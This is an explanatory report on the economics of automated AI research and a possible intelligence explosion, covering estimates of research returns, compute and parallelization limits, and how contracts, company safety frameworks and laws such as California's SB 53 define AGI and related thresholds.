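For example, suppose that doubling research effort makes progress 1.5 times as fast. Each time the software doubles in quality, research effort doubles too, but further improvements become harder to find. If the extra difficulty alone would divide the pace by 1.3, progress is 1.15 times as fast as before, and r is about 1.5. If it would divide the pace by two, progress is 0.75 times as fast as before, and r is about 0.6. In the table, the first doubling takes a year in both cases.

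| Doubling of software quality | Time taken if r is 1.5 | Time taken if r is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10 months | 16 months |
| Fifth | 7 months | 38 months |
| Tenth | 3 months | 160 months |
| First ten together | 5.7 years | 50 years |

With an r of 1.5, the doublings shorten so quickly that any number of them fits within 7.5 years. With an r of 0.6, AI keeps improving itself indefinitely, but each doubling takes a third longer than the one before, so there is recursive self-improvement without an intelligence explosion.

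### Estimates of the returns to research

Economists can estimate r from periods when research effort grew but progress stayed steady. In such a period, the extra effort just offset the extra difficulty, so r equals the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of effort. If software quality doubles every 12 months and research effort doubles every 18 months, r is 1.5.

According to Trammell and Korinek, the computing needed for many AI abilities has roughly halved each year, while the number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly. This puts r for software above one. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) made an early case that feedback could therefore overcome diminishing returns. Ho and Whitfill provide the latest estimates of r, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues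 rely on these estimates in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) but call the uncertainty substantial.

Most research has much lower returns than software:

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Research across the economy | About 0.33 |
| The same, allowing for falling average ability | About 0.6 |
| AI software | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| Semiconductors | About 5 |

Allowing for ability matters because the average researcher has probably become less able as more people have gone into research. A laboratory could avoid this decline by copying its best AI researcher. The semiconductor figure reflects decades in which chip efficiency grew five times as fast as the research workforce. It is probably too high if chip designers also benefited from discoveries in other industries, and Trammell and Korinek give the same warning about the returns in software.

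Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. In the example with an r of 1.5, a tenfold rise takes nearly seven years. The same r can produce both results because r determines whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates also depends on the starting pace and the sizes of λ and β. The eighteen-month estimate is therefore less certain than the claim that r is above one.

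That claim also has a weakness, because AI companies have increased their computing power along with their staff, whereas the number of chips stays fixed in an explosion driven by software alone. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models research effort as a combination of computing power for experiments and cognitive labour. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is below one, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort, however many AI researchers a laboratory runs.

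Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. The limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and better methods of prediction might let them keep experiments small. Settling the question will take more data.­

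Tasks that only people can do are another possible limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between two effects of better software, which makes each AI researcher cheaper to run and shrinks the share of research tasks that need a person. If people remain the bottleneck, making AI cheaper eventually stops helping, but shrinking their share of the tasks can still help a great deal. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks and plentiful AI, halving the share that only people can do lets the same staff support four times as much research. Progress could therefore accelerate before AI can do every task, if each new model takes over enough of the remaining ones.

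### Feedback between fields and from the economy

Better software also helps people and AI design chips, and better chips let more AI systems do research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Korinek and a colleague, 2026) includes such effects by modelling research as a network of sectors, where research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive.

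The network creates a *technological feedback loop*. Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chips, and r is only 0.6 in each field. Neither field could sustain an explosion alone. But if the number of AI researchers rises by 1%, software and chips each eventually become 0.6% better. Together, they let the same budget run about 1.2% more AI researchers, which is more than the initial 1%. In this simple case, the returns in the two fields add up, and an explosion requires their sum to exceed one.

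Higher output also pays for more research, which creates an *economic feedback loop*. In a simple model from Trammell and Korinek, if capital receives a third of income and people invest a constant share of output, technology that is 1% better eventually leads to a 1.5% larger capital stock. When capital does the research, effort rises by 1.5% rather than 1%, so r needs to exceed only two thirds. The estimate of 0.6 for research across the economy would fall just short of that threshold.

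Davidson and colleagues derive a general condition that combines the two loops. Growth becomes explosive, in the strict sense, if the loops together are strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns to new ideas. In their simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, a singularity occurs within six years with software research fully automated and only 5% automation in other sectors.

Automating even 5% of research can matter in a field with high returns. Suppose r is 5 for chips and AI does 5% of chip research, with an elasticity of one between research tasks. A 1% increase in AI researchers then raises effort in chip research by 0.05% and eventually improves chips by 0.25%. If r for software were 0.8, chips would add 0.25 and bring the total to 1.05, just enough for an explosion.

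A "singularity" in this kind of model is the date by which growth becomes infinite, like the end of the 7.5 years in the earlier example. It doesn't refer to any particular level of machine intelligence. The real economy would have to diverge from the model before then, and the model can't predict when. More usefully, the model predicts that growth would already be accelerating sharply within those six years.

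The simulation also assumes something that isn't yet true, since Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026. Davidson and colleagues find that bottleneck tasks don't overturn the result if automation advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and Korinek, acknowledge that there is no empirical evidence on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress.

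### Limits on working in parallel

All these calculations assume that doubling the number of researchers helps by the same proportion however many there already are. This assumption has large consequences when AI takes over the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

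A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so if each doubling makes progress 1.5 times as fast, the pace rises 58-fold. Even with an r of 0.6, software would then improve as much in eleven months as it would have in ten years at the starting pace. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as the compression of years of advances into months or less, so this would qualify, even though each doubling would take longer than the last. Acceleration continues only if r is above one, but a large burst could happen even if it isn't.

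Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that extrapolating this far is implausible. Two identical factories produce twice as many goods as one, but two research teams that write the same paper produce only one useful paper. Extra researchers, human or machine, help only if they can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time, and combine the results.

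Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many tests at once. Trammell calls such tools *parallelization technology*. In his model, useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology that lets them work in parallel.

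AI research has the same difficulty. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but each experiment contains steps that must wait for earlier ones. According to Chan and colleagues, large training runs can take three months or more. In the example with an r of 1.5, the tenth doubling takes about that long, so further acceleration would require shorter runs or ways to improve a model without retraining it. More efficient training takes less time, and laboratories already improve models after the main run, but it is unclear how much either can help.

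Researchers also have to learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating work. AIs doing research have some advantages, since they can share code and experiment logs, and a new copy doesn't need years of education. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, though developers may be able to make future AI teams more varied than human ones.

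What happens after full automation depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. Trammell describes three cases:

- It keeps up with the number of AI researchers, and the usual condition for an explosion still applies.
- It improves more slowly than the number of researchers but fast enough for progress to accelerate, so the explosion comes later.
- It improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

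The table applies these cases to the example where r is 1.5, assuming the laboratory starts with just enough parallelization technology for all its researchers.

| Rise in the number of researchers who can usefully work at once, per doubling of software quality | Change in pace per doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% or more | +15% | Any number of doublings within 7.5 years |
| 70% | +5% | Any number of doublings within about 21 years |
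| 57% | None | Steady exponential growth |

A fairly small shortfall delays the explosion by more than a decade, and a slightly larger one prevents it. The historical estimates of r can't show which case is right, because there have never been enough researchers to reach the limit. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint. He says hardly anyone has studied whether parallelization would delay an explosion, and he doesn't claim that it will. Researchers could test this by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model faster, and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

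### Automating research but not production

An intelligence explosion concerns AI software, while TAI requires a change in the economy. Trammell and Korinek find that long-run growth might change surprisingly little if AI automated research in every field but people still had to produce goods.

This is because r is only about a third across the economy. Even if machines did all the research, sustained technological progress would still require population growth, because the economy could build more machines only as its output grew, and output would still depend on workers. Automating all research raises the growth rate of technology from r times the population growth rate to r/(1 − r) times that rate. If the population grows by 1% a year, technology growth rises from 0.33% to 0.5% a year when r is one third, and from 0.6% to 1.5% when r is 0.6.

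Growth could still be rapid for a while. If AI were as capable and efficient as the human brain, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could have run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. Even a small share of the world's computing power could therefore increase research effort quickly. Some of that effort might go into robotics, and if robots learned to do the remaining work, production would become automated too. Trammell and Korinek think a temporary surge in growth from automated research could become permanent in this way.

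Automated research might also have higher returns than human research. Human brains communicate with each other slowly, but a laboratory could spend extra money on one larger AI system instead of many separate researchers. If discoveries come from combining existing ideas, a larger system might consider combinations that no person could keep in mind. Either effect could raise r above one and make growth explosive, even while producing goods and services still required people.

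Other effects could slow growth. AI may need information that only the wider economy can generate, such as records of how people solve problems at work, which a million virtual researchers couldn't produce just by thinking. Companies might also have less reason to invest if innovations came fast enough, because a better product earns its developer money only until someone else develops a better one.

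If AI automated only research, workers would probably keep a positive share of income, because production would still need them. An intelligence explosion confined to research therefore wouldn't directly cause the collapse in the labour share that models of full automation predict.

### Why one economist's models give such different answers

Korinek and colleagues find that faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, even in their extreme scenario. Korinek also co-wrote the paper that models a singularity within six years. The two results look hard to reconcile, but the models address different questions and differ most in how much AI adds to research.

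In the paper on 2030, the share of GDP spent on research follows a fixed path, so AI increases research only by raising GDP. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher than without AI, so research effort is also 32% higher. The returns to research are also low, with an r of 0.35 taken from data on the whole economy. If research effort stayed 32% higher permanently, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10% larger. By 2030, it is only 0.61% larger, because the extra research has had little time to accumulate.

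The effect is tiny mainly because AI adds so little to research effort in the model. The short horizon and low returns aren't enough to explain it, since under the same equation and the same r, the stock of ideas would be more than a third larger by 2030 if AI multiplied research effort tenfold from mid-2026.

Korinek and colleagues justify this partly by physical bottlenecks. AI in their scenarios does only cognitive work, but research also needs people to run laboratories, build prototypes and carry out trials. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones similarly models AI's effect on a field as depending on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. As with output in the simple task model, AI that did half the tasks in drug development for free could raise research output at most fourfold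 at an elasticity of 0.5, but software research has far fewer physical tasks.

The model also omits the feedback that drives an intelligence explosion, because new ideas in the model make workers more productive but don't improve AI. Any gains from recursive self-improvement have to be built into the assumptions about how much work AI can do and how productive it is. A reader who expects a rapid explosion would therefore choose more extreme assumptions, and the extra growth would count as a gain from using AI, not as part of the 0.61%. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the research effect "likely a lower bound".

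| Model | What AI automates | Does research improve the AI? | Effect of automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | All software research and 5% elsewhere | Yes | Singularity within six years |
| Trammell | All research in a field such as AI | Yes | Explosion, slower explosion or steady growth |
| Trammell and Korinek, with an r of one third | All research, but not production | Not separately | Technology growth rises from 0.33% to 0.5% a year if population grows 1% |
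| Korinek and colleagues | Part of cognitive work | No | Stock of ideas 0.07% to 0.61% larger by 2030 |

The small effect on ideas is therefore not evidence against an intelligence explosion. The simulated singularity also does not show that GDP will rise sharply by 2030, because the six years in the simulation start only once software research is fully automated.

### Why GDP might not show it

National statisticians value the research that companies do for themselves largely by its cost. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 billion a year on research, and its AI becomes a thousand times better without more staff or computing power. As long as the laboratory keeps the AI to itself, statisticians will still value its research at about $10 billion a year.

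GDP rises when other firms use the AI to produce more, so the increase depends on how widely they use it. In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, firms use AI for 12% of all work in 2030. If AI did that work for free and displaced workers moved to other tasks, output would rise by at most 29% in the simple task model with an elasticity of 0.5. Better software can't raise output past that limit until firms use AI for more of their work.

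Even generally superhuman AI might not speed up other technology much at first. Chan and colleagues mention that it takes time to run scientific experiments, build supply chains for specialised materials and meet regulations. For example, an AI laboratory could improve its models every week while a drug designed by one of those models spent years in trials.

For the same reason, slow GDP growth today is weak evidence about whether an explosion is close. Trammell and Korinek note that, under the theory, ordinary economic statistics would give little warning. The theory is therefore hard to disprove from those statistics, and useful evidence has to come from the laboratories. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research AI does and how quickly their software becomes more efficient. Better estimates of r would also require knowing how companies divide their research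 spending among people, computing for experiments and computing to run AI researchers.

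## Which definitions contracts, company rules and laws use

For several years, a definition of AGI determined what Microsoft could do with OpenAI's technology. Laws and company safety rules mostly use thresholds based on other criteria, including danger, computing power and the automation of AI research.

### The OpenAI and Microsoft agreement

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to pay for its computing. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the pre-AGI condition changed over the next seven years.

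At first, OpenAI could decide when the condition applied. *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* (Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati) reports that Microsoft had access to OpenAI's technology through 2030 unless OpenAI's board decided that the AI could outsmart humans. OpenAI stood to gain from that decision because it could then keep its most valuable technology to itself.

The Charter's definition, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, was too vague to settle a dispute over such a decision. In December 2024 The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement contained a more specific test. As Willison quotes the report, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits came to about $100 billion.

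Accounts of the test differ in two ways. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit requirement as an addition to wording much like the Charter's, so AI would have to meet both conditions. Fletcher and Khan write as though ChatGPT had to earn the money before anyone could declare AGI, whereas the wording Willison quotes requires only the ability to earn it. OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029, so waiting for actual profits would have taken many years, while a sales forecast could support a claim of the ability to earn them much sooner.

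A profit test and the Charter's definition can lead to different conclusions, in either direction. A chatbot with 500 million subscribers who each bring in $20 of profit a year would make $100 billion in ten years, even if it never replaced a single worker. But if two companies each built an AI that could do every job, and competition pushed the price down to the cost of running it, their customers would benefit enormously and neither company would make much profit. If the contract also included the Charter's condition, the chatbot would fail, but so would the AI that can do every job, because it would still make too little profit.

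The $100 billion was the amount investors could receive, so it had no connection to how much work AI can do. If OpenAI had promised them half as much, the same AI could have counted as AGI at half the profit. The test makes more sense as protection for investors, because OpenAI could withhold its technology only once the technology could earn enough to pay them in full. Fletcher and Khan add that this kind of threshold may reward delay and vagueness about what AI can do, even when the technology hasn't changed.

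### From a board decision to fixed dates

Under the terms Microsoft (2025) announced that October, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The announcement didn't name the panel's members or give the definition they would use. Six months later, Microsoft (2026) announced new terms that replaced several of the conditions about AGI with dates.

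| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032; not exclusive |
| Where OpenAI can sell access to its models for use in other software | Only on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, until AGI | On any cloud, though products normally come to Azure first |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
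| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |

The October terms had already made AGI less important to the contract. Microsoft would keep using OpenAI's models after AGI but stood to lose exclusivity, a share of revenue and access to research. The research rights covered models that OpenAI intended only for internal use, which are the models most likely to do AI research. The panel's verdict could therefore have cut Microsoft off from recursive self-improvement just as it became valuable.

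The October terms also let Microsoft pursue AGI on its own or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be subject to limits on computing power, which the companies could measure without first agreeing on what AGI was.

In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it, remained the same. The April terms make OpenAI's payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. Aguilera Briones is more cautious, because it is unclear from the published terms whether the panel still has any role. It might still matter for research rights, for example, because the April announcement covers only models and products.

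In July, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported that the companies had revised their partnership again and that Microsoft was giving up exclusive access. The April terms had already ended that exclusivity, so the report may describe the same change.

The definition has also come up in court. Fletcher and Khan cite a filing in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that claims GPT-4 and two of its successors were already a form of AGI. Few forecasters would agree, but people have a reason to argue for whichever definition suits them when a contract or founding promise depends on AGI.

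### Company safety thresholds

AI could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon long before it can do most human jobs. Sarma and colleagues say this is why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind base their safety frameworks on particular dangerous abilities instead of on AGI. Automated AI research is one of those abilities. The table paraphrases the thresholds for it in the companies' 2025 frameworks.

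| Framework | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, "High" | AI helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Stronger security |
| The same, "Critical" | AI research is fully automated, shown by a superhuman AI researcher or by fivefold faster progress sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
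| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, lower threshold | AI can do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for Anthropic | Stronger security and a written case that the risks of misaligned AI are acceptable |
| The same, higher threshold | AI dramatically speeds up AI progress | The same written case, and security against theft by governments |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, acceleration | People have used AI to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security and a safety review |
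| The same, automation | AI can replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at a similar cost | Still stronger security and a safety review |

Companies revise these documents often. For example, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. The table shows each company's thresholds in 2025 and may not match its current rules.

Some of these thresholds concern what AI can do, and others concern the pace of research. Anthropic's lower threshold is AI that can serve as a drop-in remote worker in a single junior job, so AI could meet it without meeting any definition of AGI. OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold speed-up measures the pace of research directly, which makes it stronger evidence of an important change, but the evidence arrives late. If OpenAI waited three months to be sure that the faster pace would last, its AI would have advanced as much as it previously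 did in fifteen months. This delay is presumably why the framework also accepts a superhuman AI researcher as sufficient evidence.

Sarma and colleagues suggest a simpler signal for governments. If AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research, planners should reconsider any assumption that advanced AI is far away. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research in August 2026 is about half that level, though leading research is not the same as automating it. Sarma and colleagues think AI companies are best placed to measure how much of their research is automated. But a company that publishes these numbers when others don't might attract regulators or help competitors, so they suggest that companies agree on common measurements or that governments arrange for companies to share information.

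### What the laws measure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It doesn't depend on a definition of AGI, TAI or superintelligence. The strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

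California's law combines measures of computing power, revenue and harm. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also uses computing power and the $500 million revenue threshold. It will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

Computing power is a convenient measure because a developer knows how much it has used before a model is finished, and nobody has to agree on what intelligence is. Sarma and colleagues still consider it crude, because the same amount of computing can produce very different abilities, companies can design models to stay just below the threshold, and outsiders often can't check the figures. The threshold also becomes less strict as software improves. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take a tenth as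 many in a little over three years. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model without the law applying to it.

SB 53 covers part of the period before a model reaches the public. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The summaries could cover models involved in recursive self-improvement, but the duty depends on catastrophic risk, so faster research alone doesn't trigger it.

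At least one federal bill defines superintelligence. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, uses the term for AI that can work autonomously for long periods, matches or exceeds people in most domains, and may be able to modify itself in ways that escape human control. This combines a level of ability with something like self-improvement. The required level is much lower than Bostrom's, since AI that only matched people in most domains, which many researchers would call AGI, could qualify. AI that far exceeded people but couldn't change itself would meet Bostrom's definition but might not meet the bill's.

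Congress is considering three newer proposals, none of which is law. Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026) compares Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which would leave the developer's internal use of the model as the main gap. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating recursive improvement, because it would let the government require limits on how fast AI's abilities grow. Such a limit could apply even if people still did most of the research.

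### Limiting how far AI exceeds people

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get".

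Their proposal treats superintelligence as a level of ability, so it would apply whether people or AI had done the research. It requires a way to measure that level. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity.

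Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model gets rewards for completing tasks, so it can become much better at programming or research without becoming better at predicting text. A company could stay within the limit while its AI became far more capable.

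This is a serious problem for the proposal because the training that perplexity doesn't reflect is also the training most likely to produce a good AI researcher. Perplexity might still be useful alongside direct tests of ability. Used alone, it has the same weakness as the computing threshold in SB 53, which is easy to state as a number but only loosely related to the danger.

### Who controls the definition

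Sarma and colleagues cite RAND's 2024 "Day After Artificial General Intelligence" war games, in which players' policy advice depended on how they defined AGI and how much lead time they expected. For example, a player who pictures AGI as an AI that does research might want to secure the laboratory, while one who pictures millions of office workers losing their jobs might want to expand unemployment insurance. The finding doesn't separate the effect of the definition from that of the expected lead time, and governments may not act the way players advise in an exercise.

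If the definition affects the decision, it matters who controls it. Aguilera Briones proposed an audit in June 2026 that has two parts. The first scores a definition as low, partial or high on five questions:

- Can people turn it into a test with an agreed result?
- Does it require broad ability?
- Is it explicit about whether AI must act autonomously?
- Does it specify whom or what AI must match?
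- Does it keep the same meaning over time?

OpenAI's Charter gets "partial" on all five. The second part records, without scoring, who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies that AI has met the definition, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise the definition. Aguilera Briones keeps the two parts separate so that a precise definition can't hide a conflict of interest.

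The table applies three of the audit's questions to the thresholds in contracts, company rules and laws.

| Threshold | Who wrote it | Who decides whether AI has met it | Who may revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in the OpenAI contract, before October 2025 | The two companies | OpenAI | The two companies |
| The same, from October 2025 | The two companies | OpenAI, then the expert panel | The two companies |
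| Automated research in a company's safety framework | The company | The company | The company |
| 10^26 operations in SB 53 | California's legislature | The developer counts, and the state can enforce | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state agency |

The October 2025 contract had more outside checking than the safety frameworks have, although it was mainly about money. SB 53 has the most accountable revision process, but its threshold is the weakest indicator of what AI can do.

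Aguilera Briones is particularly concerned about governments that adopt definitions written elsewhere. The nineteen countries in a Latin American AI index receive about 1.12% of the world's AI investment, although they produce 6.6% of world output. OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate their definition when it stopped suiting them, but a country that had based its rules on that definition would have had no say. A country can borrow a definition, but it needs enough expertise to challenge it and to refuse later changes.

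The audit is a proposal that nobody has yet validated. Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, applied the method and scored them, so it is unknown whether others would reach the same scores.

### Which definition gives enough warning

A contract and a safety rule need different definitions because errors in applying them have different consequences. Wrongly classifying a model as dangerous might delay its release by a few weeks, while wrongly declaring AGI under the old contract could have deprived Microsoft of rights worth billions of dollars. Aguilera Briones accepts that a definition meant to trigger early protection should allow false alarms that would be unacceptable in one meant to settle disputes.

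For safety, the most useful signals are specific dangerous abilities and the automation of AI research, both measured before a company uses a model widely, even internally. Waiting for AGI could delay safety measures too long, and waiting for TAI almost certainly would.

**Labour support** should depend on economic measures, but neither AGI nor TAI is a good trigger. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, unemployment reaches 11.9% by 2030, yet a programme triggered only when AI does most work, or when growth reaches 30%, would pay nothing. Even responding to effects as they appear, as Sarma and colleagues suggest, would leave little time, since the extreme scenario looks much like the others until the end of 2027. A government could instead pass a law in advance that starts payments when unemployment rises, or starting pay falls, in the occupations that use AI most. It wouldn't have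 to prove that AI was the cause, because people who lose their jobs need support either way.

**For competition policy**, regulators get the earliest warning from the pace of research inside each company. Suppose two companies have equally good AI software that doubles in quality every year, until one automates its research and its software starts doubling every three months. A year later, its software is eight times as good as its rival's. If it has kept the new models to itself, prices and market shares will look the same as before, and a regulator who waited for TAI would find the lead much harder to reverse. Regulators would also need to know who can use the best models, since an exclusive licence can keep competitors out however capable the models are.
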